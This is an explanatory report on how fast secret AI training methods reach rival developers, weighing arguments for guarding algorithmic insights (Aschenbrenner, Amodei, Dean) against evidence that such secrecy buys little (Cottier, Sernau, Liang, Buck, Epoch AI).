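# How quickly secret AI training methods spread to rival developers

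## What developers keep secret and how the delay is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment comes next. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, sell access to the strongest models and publish little about how they train them. Rivals have often arrived at much the same methods anyway, sometimes within months and sometimes after a few years. This delay matters to the companies because part of their lead depends on it, and to governments that want to keep certain abilities away from certain users. Estimates of the delay differ widely, partly because people measure different intervals.

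### How a developer makes a model

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer collects an enormous amount of text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and trains a neural network to predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more likely. The result is a file of parameters, usually called the weights.

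Meta's researchers published an unusually candid account of one such run in *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022). They trained a network of 175 billion parameters on 992 Nvidia A100 chips, using roughly 180 billion tokens of text. The paper gives the settings in full, including 96 layers, batches of two million tokens, and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) that rose for the first 2,000 steps and then fell. Much of the work went beyond choosing these settings. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts over two months. When the training error shot up, the team went back to an earlier saved copy, lowered the learning rate and tried again. They also tried a different adjustment algorithm, but switched back when progress stalled. People who have been through this once have knowledge that no list of settings contains, usually called tacit knowledge.

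A pretrained model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions rather than an answer. Post-training turns it into an assistant. One method is to train it on example conversations. For ChatGPT, people wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the AI, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). Another method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer and score it.

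### Methods, weights, data and compute

Compute (chips, and the time and electricity to run them) and data go into this process, and weights come out. The training method is the know-how in between. RAND, an American policy research organization, published a careful definition of such know-how in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use "algorithmic insights" for the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, and they sort these into three categories:

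- Pretraining insights include network designs, training algorithms, ways of cleaning data, and scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, its data and its compute.
- Post-training insights include RLHF and cheap ways of adapting a finished model.
- Inference and deployment insights make a trained model faster, cheaper or more capable in use, for example by prompting it to reason step by step.

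The definition excludes weights, raw datasets, compute and anything already public. "Training method" is a narrower term, covering only the pretraining and post-training categories.

Someone who steals a model's weight file can run the model the same day. A stolen training method is useful only to a thief with enough chips, data and engineers to carry it out, who can then apply it to successive generations of models.

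Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how easily an insight gets out. Size matters because a person can memorize a few lines of pseudocode but not a complete training pipeline, which may run to tens of thousands of lines. Access is the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs. Medium is where the insight is kept, whether in code, documents, slides for management or only a few researchers' heads. Observability is whether outsiders can infer the insight from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, but anyone who used the first reasoning models could see that they worked through a problem before answering.

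An insight's value to whoever obtains it also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how well it carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays useful, which depends on whether something better replaces it and how soon someone else discovers it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put shelf life anywhere from weeks to years.

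An insight's value does not appear to be strongly linked to how easy it is to protect. For example, the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind GPT-4 and its predecessors, is compact enough that someone could have learned it by overhearing a phone call. That view rests largely on the judgment of 20 invited experts, and a count of actual leaks might give a different result.

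Developers can release a model's weights and its training method separately. OpenAI published the design and settings of GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, but kept the weights private. Meta was more open with OPT. It released the models of up to 66 billion parameters, offered researchers the largest one on request, and published its code and a logbook of the training run. Many open-weight models come with far less documentation. Anyone can download the parameters and see the network's design, but the developer keeps back the data mix, the failed experiments and the details of post-training, even when the model is nearly as capable as closed ones. Access to the weights can still reveal some of the innovations behind them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note.

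### When publication stopped

The leading laboratories still published a good deal in the GPT-3 era. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, covers the spread of nine language models of that generation. The developers of all nine had published details of the training process, the architecture and the hyperparameters (the settings a developer chooses for a run). They released training code, datasets and weights much less often. Cottier was 70% confident that the top three developers then, Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would become more closed.

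OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) describes how the model was made in one paragraph. It says GPT-4 is a transformer that was trained to predict the next token in public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with RLHF. OpenAI withheld the model's size and the rest of the architecture, the hardware, the amount of compute, how the dataset was built and the training method. It cited competition and safety, and said it planned to give further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

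The report still showed rivals that large training runs of this kind behave predictably. OpenAI had fitted a curve, *L(C) = aC^b + c*, to a series of smaller models, where *L* is the model's prediction error, *C* is the compute used in training, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants found from the data. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final error, although none of the smaller models had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI plotted compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so rivals could not tell from the curve how large the run was.

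*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), a paper by outside researchers, worked backwards from that graph to estimate that the model had roughly 17 trillion parameters, about a hundred times as many as GPT-3, and was trained on some 28 trillion tokens. The researchers had to assume that an older published scaling law still applied and that computer code and ordinary language behave alike, and OpenAI's report gave no figure to check the estimate against.

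### Five dates and two delays

The history of a secret method can contain five dates that matter here:

1. the originator's first internal use of it;
2. the first release, meaning a public product or announcement that shows its effect;
3. the first leak or partial disclosure, for instance through an employee who changes jobs;
4. the first public recipe, complete enough for others to follow;
5. the first comparable model from a rival.

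They may not come in this order. A rival may succeed before anyone publishes a recipe, and may then publish the recipe itself.

The delay from first use runs from the originator's first internal use of a method to its reproduction elsewhere. A reproduction means that another developer trains a model by the method, without the originator's help, and shows comparable results. This delay is the better measure of how long the originator had the method to itself, but outsiders seldom know when it began. The delay from release starts at the first public product or announcement. It is much easier to date and comes closer to measuring how long rivals needed once they knew there was something to find, but it leaves out any head start the originator had before then.

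The date a rival acquires a method is as hard to establish as the date the method was discovered. The rival may also keep its success quiet, so the date on its paper is only the latest possible date. And a rival model that scores equally well may have been trained without the original method. Sytsma (2026) observes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. A competitor might therefore match a result with newer chips and its own techniques, or by training on the original model's answers (distillation), which transfers ability without revealing how the first developer achieved it.

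### GPT-3 as a worked example

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind, Google's well-funded sister laboratory in London, had trained a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, but did not publish the Gopher paper until December 2021. The delay was therefore seven months if measured to Gopher's training and 19 months if measured to its publication. According to Cottier, Meta was the first to deliberately replicate GPT-3, with OPT-175B in May 2022. He lists this delay as 23 months in his table and rounds it to two years in his text.

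The starting date is just as uncertain. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have had the GPT-3 paper ready four months earlier than it did, and that DeepMind could have had the Gopher paper ready nine months earlier. He thinks both companies waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Moving the start back four months gives a second set of estimates. All figures in the table are approximate and in months.

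| Clock starts when | Gopher trained (December 2020) | Gopher published (December 2021) | OPT-175B published (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI could have had its paper ready (about January 2020) | 11 | 23 | 27 |
| OpenAI published its paper (May 2020) | 7 | 19 | 23 |

Even the upper row understates the delay from first use, because OpenAI had to train the model before it could write the paper. All six figures describe the same model, yet the highest is almost four times the lowest. The 7 or the 11 is more relevant to a race between leading laboratories, while the last column shows how long it took before a wider circle of researchers could get comparable weights.

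That column depends on accepting OPT-175B as a successful replication of GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues aimed to roughly match GPT-3 and largely followed its published settings. With no worked examples in its prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and fell short on three. With one or several examples, it did worse on average. Cottier required a difference of no more than 2%, a threshold he calls somewhat arbitrary, and OPT-175B barely met it, scoring about 2% worse across 14 benchmarks. After readers told him that the model was much weaker than GPT-3 in practice, he wrote that he would probably no longer class it as a successful replication. In that case, the delay lasted beyond May 2022.

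Cottier distinguishes four mechanisms by which a model or method reaches another developer. In open publication, the original developers release the model or method, or allow its release. In replication, another team trains a model of identical architecture from scratch and comes within the 2%. In incremental research, a team makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets something as good or better. In multiple discovery, two groups reach the same result independently. He left out leaks and espionage, which did not seem to have played a part by then. Incremental research was the most common mechanism, accounting for nine GPT-3-like models before OPT-175B. A laboratory that can afford to copy a rival's model can usually afford to try to improve on it, which is probably one reason a deliberate copy took so long to appear.

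Cost was the main reason for the others' delay. Cottier ranks access to compute as the largest obstacle, followed by machine-learning and engineering expertise. He estimates that compute for an average project cost 16 times as much as salaries, with a 90% interval of 3 to 81 times. He puts OpenAI's total compute bill for GPT-3, including trial and error, at $49 million, and Meta's for OPT-175B, two years later, at $6 million. Better chips explain part of the drop. Published details also saved a little. He estimates that knowing all of GPT-3's hyperparameters would reduce the compute cost of replicating it by about 8%.

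Google and DeepMind, by contrast, already had the chips, the data and the engineers. But Cottier thinks that before GPT-3 they had not realized how useful such models would be, or how predictably they would improve with size. They learned this from GPT-3's success, and he doubts that the other published details made much difference to them.

OpenAI had published the method, so the delays of 7 and 23 months measure how long rivals took to find the money, people and motivation to use it, not how long secrecy held them back. Estimating the effect of secrecy requires asking what would have happened without the papers. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and the scaling laws behind it, about six months would have passed before someone else discovered either the laws or a model of similar ability. His 90% interval is 1 to 18 months.

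Cottier acknowledges that this is an informed guess. Many of his figures are uncertain by a factor of ten, his cases all come from one narrow field, and many of his conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. He also said his findings depended on conditions at the time, when training was very expensive and developers kept their model weights private. If compute became less of a barrier while models stayed closed, he expected publication habits and information security around methods to matter more than they did in 2022.

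## The case for guarding training methods

When OpenAI published its method for GPT-3, most rivals still lacked the money, the staff and a reason to try it. By 2024 several companies had all three. Supporters of keeping training methods secret argue that the method is now the main thing a well-funded rival lacks.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument most forcefully in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems smarter than people, and was starting an AI investment firm when the essays came out. The essays are about the contest between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

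### Aschenbrenner's argument

AI improves through larger clusters (the banks of chips on which developers train models) and through better methods, and Aschenbrenner thinks the two contribute about equally. He estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result roughly threefold each year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a similar rate for language models between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a two-year lead in methods is worth as much as a cluster about ten times larger, and a four-year lead as much as one about a hundred times larger. Aschenbrenner roughly estimates that American controls on chip exports triple compute costs for Chinese laboratories, an increase that one year of leaked methods would offset.

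He also expected extra compute to stop helping at some point. Models at the time learned mostly from text that people had written, and developers were running out of it. Aschenbrenner thought developers would get past this "data wall" with reinforcement learning, training text written by models themselves, and some equivalent of self-play. He compared this to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first imitated human games and then improved by playing against itself. In his view, a country that never found the equivalent for language models would be stuck, however many chips it owned.

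He therefore argued that training methods needed the strictest protection years before model weights did. He thought stealing GPT-4's weights in 2024 would do little for China without the training methods behind them. Stealing weights would become disastrous once the model was an AGI, which he expected around 2027. But developers have to work out the methods for such a model years beforehand, and he believed they were already doing so. Without the strictest protection, he predicted, the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has now passed, and the reasoning models that grew out of this work are the obvious test of his warning.

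Aschenbrenner expected the gap to widen between companies, between countries, and between closed and open models, now that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing. He did not see the good open models of 2024 as evidence against this, because the laboratories had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier, which let others build decent models.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), asked Aschenbrenner why Chinese researchers would not find the crucial idea themselves if it is simple enough to write on a napkin, given that inventors often reach the same result at about the same time. Aschenbrenner replied that the know-how comes in layers. The basic approach takes a minute to explain, but making it work depends on many details. Very large training runs also require tacit engineering knowledge, which he expected China to master unaided. Patel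 asked why China could manage the engineering but not the reinforcement learning. Aschenbrenner said he didn't know, and drew a comparison with the atomic bomb. He said that Enrico Fermi reluctantly held back his 1940 measurements on graphite, and that German physicists, relying on a mistaken measurement of their own, wrongly chose heavy water instead.

That story shows that a secret can sometimes lead a rival astray, but one case can't establish how often this happens. The assumed lead is the weakest part of the argument, since the tenfold and hundredfold figures hold only if American laboratories would otherwise stay years ahead of capable people working on the same problems.

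### Secrets a few lines long

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had described the same kind of asset on the Dwarkesh Podcast in the summer of 2023. Anthropic calls its efficiency improvements "compute multipliers" because they are equivalent to having more compute. It told employees about a multiplier only if they needed to know, so very few people could leak them all, though more could leak one. Amodei compared this to the way intelligence services and resistance cells work. He said some secrets are like a one-line equation. He guaranteed that if everyone in a company of a thousand knows every secret, the company has both a leaker and a spy. He encouraged competitors to take similar precautions, even though their leaks helped Anthropic in the short run.

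In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them, thought they might be succeeding, and asked the American government for help. He gave no example and did not explain the figure, but it isn't outlandish. A change that saves a tenth of the compute in a billion-dollar training run saves $100 million the first time anyone uses it.

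*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop through that year, tries to measure how small these secrets are. Dean imagines ranking everything sensitive that a laboratory learned in the past month by usefulness and keeping the top 10 kilobytes, a few pages of text. He considers the laboratory's security broken if a thief gets more than one of those kilobytes. Stealing the weights would mean moving about two terabytes a month. Dean calls this a difference of around a million times, but his figures make it about two billion. Limits on data leaving a building might stop the theft of weights, but they wouldn't stop an employee from memorizing the smaller secrets.

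Dean estimated that about 1,000 people at the leading American company had fairly broad access to such information. He assumed that 0.5% of them, or five people, were compromised, which is roughly the rate he gives for spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff. Bribing an office cleaner with $5,000 might also be enough to get the information. These numbers are informed guesses, and only some of the forecast drew on anonymous polls at security workshops.

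The scenario only partly supports Aschenbrenner. American companies guard their methods poorly throughout 2026, yet China stays about six months behind. The gap narrows sharply in early 2027, when China steals the weights of a finished model. In this forecast, a lead can last for some time even when methods are poorly guarded, and the theft of weights does the most to reduce it.

Aschenbrenner is more hopeful about keeping methods secret. He thinks only dozens of people at a laboratory need the key details of any one breakthrough, even if many more know the general idea. He compares laboratories to quantitative trading firms, which make money from mathematical strategies. People in the business told him they could give a competitor most of their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation, yet such firms often keep their advantage for years. Protecting methods from a determined government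 would take far more than the precautions trading firms use.

### What a thief can do with a method

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some methods more valuable, in certain respects, than any single model, because a thief can reuse a method in one model after another. They call this a "generative advantage" and give RLHF as an example. Someone who had obtained its core techniques before publication would have had nothing to deploy immediately, but could have made each later language model much more useful. A thief without the chips or engineers to use a method might still sell it to someone who had them.

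In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China and technology, Amodei said that using a model's stolen weights to develop the next model is much harder than running them, because the model's makers have optimized it for their own computers.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods a laboratory should hide. They suggest that a developer consider whether a method could enable serious harm, how likely others are to discover it independently, what competitors are doing, and how fast AI as a whole should advance. They consider it highly contested whether society gains or loses when general improvements spread. A reader can accept their account of why methods are valuable and still want most of them published.

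### How long a secret must last

A developer may keep a method secret to make money, to keep its country ahead, or to gain time for safety work. How long the method needs to stay secret varies considerably with the purpose.

Secrecy can bring a **commercial return** however briefly it lasts. A method that saves compute still does so after rivals learn of it, but until then they must pay more or sell a weaker product. Even a few months of secrecy, about the time between one major model and the next, can therefore be worthwhile. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a rival model's strength accounted for 80 to 90% of how much it mattered as competition. He also said that some companies hide their models' intermediate reasoning because this makes distillation much harder. OpenAI cited competition when it withheld GPT-4's training method, and it could benefit from that decision without keeping the method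 secret for years.

**National advantage** requires keeping secrets for longer. A rival country that gets each new method a year late stays about a year behind on methods, so each secret has to last as long as the lead it supports. Aschenbrenner wants a lead of one to two years. When Patel suggested that parallel invention might leave a smaller gap, Aschenbrenner answered that two years "makes all the difference" and that six months or a year would still matter greatly. He reasons that in an "intelligence explosion", AI systems would take over AI research and speed it up enormously, so a year might separate a roughly human-level system from one far beyond human ability. Without such an acceleration, a year's lead would be worth much less.

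A method for getting past the data wall would have to stay secret even longer. If an American laboratory found one in 2024, it would have to guard the method for about three years to keep China stuck until AGI arrived in 2027. Aschenbrenner did not think the United States could make up for a leak by moving faster, because China might build power stations and data centers more quickly and could then win with the same methods and more chips.

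Amodei told ChinaTalk that two years was the largest feasible American lead and the one to aim for. He expected the critical period to fall in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. He wanted to create that lead mainly through export controls, and to use security to stop China from stealing the strongest models. His two years are therefore a target for the overall lead rather than an estimate of how long a training method will stay secret. In Dean's forecast, the lead is about six months and starts to matter more in 2026, as AI begins to speed up AI research.

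**Time for safety work** could mean a pause of about six months. Aschenbrenner wants room for an extra six months of alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, during the intelligence explosion. Amodei suggested spending perhaps six months of a two-year lead on making sure American systems were safe. The remaining 18 months matter to his plan, because a country that is six months ahead and pauses for six months loses its lead. He thinks two evenly matched countries would have little reason to slow down. He sees less need for one American company to be ahead of the others, because a law can bind all of them at once.

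A longer lead creates only the opportunity, and its holder could instead spend the time making models more powerful. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) trace the plan for an American lead to Aschenbrenner and Amodei and judge it unacceptably dangerous. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction the likely result of building superhuman AI soon. They favor an international halt to frontier development and list security for algorithmic secrets among the research questions for it. They think the halt might have to last decades, so any secret it depended on would presumably have to be kept that long.

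The safety argument also implies that developers should share some methods. Amodei said he would be happy for DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, to copy Anthropic's techniques for making models more reliable. In practice, the methods to share are hard to separate from the methods to guard, because a technique such as RLHF makes a model both better behaved and more useful.

### Why laboratories guarded their methods so loosely

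The companies that owned these secrets did little to protect them, given how much they are said to be worth. Aschenbrenner himself described thousands of people with access to the most important secrets, almost no background checks, and researchers discussing their work at San Francisco parties.

He explains this as a tragedy of the commons. If good security slows research by 10%, a company that adopts it alone falls behind its American competitors, while the whole country benefits. If every company adopted it, American research would move at 90% of its former pace, but the country would keep its advantage, which he thinks is far better than having everything stolen. He also blames habit, because the laboratories had the security of startups and put commercial interests first when they faced hard choices. The Chinese government had not yet put its full effort into stealing from them, so he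 thought ordinary corporate precautions would do for the moment.

Dean adds that American companies had less to gain from strict security because DeepSeek was close behind and giving its strong models away. He expected companies to tighten the security of their weights in 2026, as their lead in automating research became more valuable, but doubted that they would do enough that year to keep small secrets from leaking.

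The commons argument works well for foreign espionage, where much of the loss falls on the country, but less well for leaks to other American companies, where the laboratory bears the loss itself. Trading firms face the same risk and keep their secrets. AI companies may have been careless, as Aschenbrenner believes, or they may have judged that competitors would soon find most methods anyway and that open discussion among their own researchers was worth more than secrecy. Anthropic's compartments are some evidence that at least one laboratory thought secrecy was worth the inconvenience, although Amodei said in 2023 that the company had introduced them only in the previous few months.

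## The case that secrecy buys little

People who doubt the value of secrecy often treat two separate claims as one. The first is that training methods reach rivals within months, whatever the originator does. The second is that a method is worth little even while it stays secret, because a developer's lead comes from its compute, data and accumulated know-how. If methods are valuable but leak, better security might be worth paying for, whereas if they are worth little, even keeping them perfectly secret would do little to protect a developer's lead.

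### Why methods might spread anyway

The best-known argument that methods won't stay secret is a memo that circulated inside Google in April 2023. Fortune (2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer. An anonymous person shared the memo on a public Discord server, and in May Patel and Ahmad (2023) printed it in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they disagreed with it. A "moat" is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors away. Dylan Patel runs the research firm SemiAnalysis.

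Sernau told his colleagues that Google had "no secret sauce". Its researchers kept leaving for other companies, so he thought Google should assume those companies knew whatever it knew. Language model research had also become cheap enough for universities and hobbyists all over the world, and their discoveries would make Google's secrets less valuable.

His evidence came mostly from the six weeks after the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in early March 2023. With low-rank adaptation, a technique that trains a small set of changes instead of adjusting every parameter, almost anyone could customize such a model for about $100. At the end of March, a group from several universities released Vicuna, a chatbot with 13 billion parameters that cost $300 to train. In mid-April, a project called Open Assistant released a model and a dataset for RLHF. In comparisons with ChatGPT, people preferred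 the Open Assistant model 48.3% of the time.

Almost all of these projects started from weights that Meta had paid to pretrain. Vicuna also learned from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, which is distillation. Outsiders had found cheap ways to finish a model, but they didn't necessarily know how Google or OpenAI pretrained one. Sernau's claim that the best small models were already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT also looks premature. In a 2026 analysis based on a composite benchmark score, SemiAnalysis found that open models didn't match GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT in 2023, until July 2024. The first to match it had 405 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as Vicuna.

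The point about departing staff has held up better. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, repeated it in early 2026 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*. He was sure no company would have technology that others could not get, because researchers change jobs so often. He expected budgets and hardware to set companies apart instead. The other guest, Nathan Lambert, leads post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that releases its models with their data and code. He agreed that ideas flow fairly freely, but thought human effort and each organization's culture limited what companies could do with them.

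Secrets can spread even when staff don't change jobs. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, says it is accepted in Silicon Valley that people discuss their models' latest technical secrets with friends after work. Chinese laboratories share more deliberately and build on one another's work, which he thinks lets new standards take hold faster. He puts the best open models about six months behind the best closed ones and expects a lag of six to nine months to continue. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral researcher at MIT, estimated the lag at three to six months in Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*. He explained that much progress now comes from further training of existing models, so a rival can respond without pretraining a new one.

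These lags measure performance, not knowledge of the method. Lambert suspects that the benchmarks overstate how good open models are, because averages hide weaknesses and the leading American laboratories have a better idea of which abilities matter. The gap has stayed steady even though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have far more money for chips and data than the developers of open models. Lambert says many experts would have expected the gap to widen, and he wonders whether increases in compute are bringing smaller gains. Another possible reason is that methods keep spreading.

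In his Interconnects newsletter article *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, Lambert called DeepSeek-R1 a true replication of OpenAI's o1, which had come out four months earlier. Shortly afterwards, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*, he said that American laboratories had been using reinforcement learning on language models for several years without sharing every detail. The delay between the first use of these methods and their replication may therefore have been much longer than four months.

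### Ideas travel more easily than teams

In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng argued that secrets don't last. DeepSeek had recently published multi-head latent attention, a network design that cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount, and the interviewer asked whether others would quickly copy it. Liang answered that closed methods give only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing this fast, and that even OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up. He considered DeepSeek's lasting advantage to be its team, with the know-how and culture that its members built up as they worked.

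"There are no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost," he said. In theory anyone could copy Nvidia's chips, he explained, but a competitor would have to build a team from nothing and then catch up with a product that had improved in the meantime. DeepSeek's new design also took time. One young researcher had the idea after studying how earlier designs had evolved, and a team then spent months getting it to work.

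Liang therefore agrees with only part of the Google memo. He agrees that a rival will get the idea, but he expects the originator to stay ahead for some time because the rival won't get the people who made it work. He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best in the world. Weaker model design and training doubled the compute they needed, and less efficient use of data doubled it again. If that was right, a good deal of know-how had not reached them by the summer of 2024. Liang said DeepSeek was trying to close these gaps.

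### Why a secret might be worth little while it lasts

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tried to estimate how much outsiders miss. He guessed that all the private information he would get from a job at a leading AI company would be as useful as a crystal ball that showed him what he would know about 2.5 months from now. The company employees he had asked gave similar answers.

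Even within this small advantage, Buck ranked algorithms and network designs last, behind knowledge of safety work and of unreleased models. He doesn't think the companies have "that much secret sauce". His main evidence is that open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones, even though open-weight developers have less compute and worse data. He would expect a wider gap if the closed companies also had much better methods.

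Buck's figure of 2.5 months isn't comparable with the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to protect. Buck was valuing information by how much it would help him make AI go well. He might learn little about risk from a method that halves the cost of training, but that method could still be extremely valuable to a competitor. He also already hears plenty of gossip from company staff, and he says he isn't very sure of the figure.

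He also makes exceptions. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws tell a developer how to divide its compute between a larger model and more data. OpenAI staff had early evidence that more reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps wouldn't be enough for massive gains in ability. OpenAI also kept o1 secret for ten months, and Buck had heard that the company wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the approach. These exceptions include some of the most important advances of the past few years, so they considerably weaken the general claim.

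One reader who replied to the post thought Buck had overrated the open models. The reader argued that closed models make better use of extra computation when they answer a question, and that open developers concentrate on coding and agent tasks, so the gap is wider on other tasks. The reader also suspected that more benchmark questions end up in the training data of open models. Buck adds in a footnote that many open developers have probably relied on distillation, which would mean their methods are further behind than their scores suggest. The reader still agreed that the companies have few important secrets, and credited their lead mostly to compute. That may be true, but if these objections are right, the performance of open models is weak evidence for it.

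Another reply, closer to Liang's view, was that someone who could read everything inside a laboratory would still learn less than someone who could run experiments there. On this account, the valuable part of the know-how is never written down, so a thief could not get it by stealing documents.

Buck thinks employees' knowledge advantage over outsiders is greatest in alignment training. He says outsiders know very little, for example, about how the leading companies do character training, the part of post-training that shapes a model's personality and values. One reader was puzzled by the secrecy, since character training seems less commercially sensitive than methods that make models more capable, and the moral case for publishing it is stronger. Another thought it was already fairly open, because OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, and Anthropic writes about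 its models' characters and has worked on an open implementation. Both could be right, since a company can describe the behavior it wants without revealing how it trains for it. If Buck is right, character training hasn't spread on its own, perhaps because competitors have had less reason to pursue it.

### Compute and data

The research organization Epoch AI has made the strongest case that compute keeps the leading developers ahead. Its *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't keep up by copying the leaders' innovations. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Even if a smaller company learned a leader's methods the moment a model came out, it would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the leader would move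 further ahead. The leaders also copy smaller rivals by reading their papers and hiring their researchers.

Epoch AI accepts that copying can be fast. Academics working from limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI also acknowledges that its evidence is limited and that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could overturn its conclusion.

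This argument is strongest when the rival is much poorer. If two companies have equal compute, a method that halves the cost of training gives one of them a large advantage until the other finds it. OpenAI might therefore lose little if a small developer learned its methods, but much more if Google did.

Data may be harder to copy than methods. In July 2026 a transcript of a meeting between Liang and DeepSeek's investors leaked, and The Low Down, a newsletter about Asian business, translated parts of it. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that the transcript is genuine. According to the transcript, Liang said that the American lead lay mainly in high-quality human-annotated data. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic had started earlier and had more money, while Chinese companies had worked on it seriously for only about six months, and that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labeling data. He expected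 Chinese developers to be handling the problem fairly well within a year, and thought that extra money wouldn't get them there much faster. Developers already know that good examples make better models, so secrecy has little to do with this delay.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy also has drawbacks that developers have to weigh against any delay it causes rivals, most obviously duplicated work. Sernau warned that Google risked repeating work done elsewhere because it gave too little attention to outside research. Another reader of Buck's post pointed out that this can get worse when a company trusts its own secrets too much, because its staff may dismiss good outside work on the same problem. Rivals also waste effort when each has to repeat the others' experiments, though publication would prevent only part of this. MiniMax and Zhipu AI can draw on the shared work of other Chinese laboratories,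 yet Epoch AI found that both still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. In the leaked transcript, Liang complained that too many Chinese companies were building the same kind of model, although many of them publish their work.

**Slower outside checking** does harm that is harder to measure. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) draw on computer security, where researchers have learned over decades that systems become safer when many outsiders examine them and publish the flaws they find. They concede that hiding a design can make an attacker's job harder, but relying on that is dangerous, and so is losing the corrections that outsiders would have offered. Openness doesn't guarantee those corrections, because somebody still has to study the system and its developers have to fix the faults.

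The comparison with AI is imperfect, since a company hides its training method mainly to keep competitors from using it. But the secrecy also hurts outside researchers. Buck would like to know more about how companies train reasoning models, because rewarding a model's final answers might also change how it writes out its reasoning. That could make the written reasoning a worse guide to what the model is doing, and it's hard to tell how serious this problem is without knowing the training method.

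Secrecy may also make recruitment harder. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and that it helped attract talent, because researchers take pride in seeing others follow their work. This is more plausible for DeepSeek than for OpenAI. As ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* (2026) explains, DeepSeek gives its models away and earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay to use them on its servers, so it depends less on having something nobody else has. The closed American companies don't seem short of applicants. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Some of that pay may compensate researchers for work they can't publish, but rich companies competing for the same people would pay well anyway.

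### Where the two sides disagree

The case for secrecy and the case against it give different answers to six questions.

- **Does secrecy lengthen the delay that publication would leave anyway?** A rival with the complete recipe still needs chips, engineers and time for a training run. Secrecy deserves credit only for the delay beyond that.
- **Does a released product reveal enough to rebuild the method?** If it does, a company can keep its secret only by holding back the product. Lambert expects something close to this. In a June 2026 article for Interconnects, he predicted that the leading companies would offer outside developers their best models later, partly to prevent distillation.
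- **Do data and know-how stay behind once the idea is out?** Liang thinks know-how does, at least for a while. Lambert, speaking of DeepSeek's unusually detailed papers, said that reproducing a model costs far more without its data and code.
- **Do rivals rediscover methods or copy them?** Better security can stop copying, but it can do nothing about a competitor who has the same idea. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on rivals not finding the crucial methods themselves.
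- **How much of a lead is technique?** Aschenbrenner gives better methods about half the credit for progress, while Epoch AI thinks compute matters most in deciding who leads.
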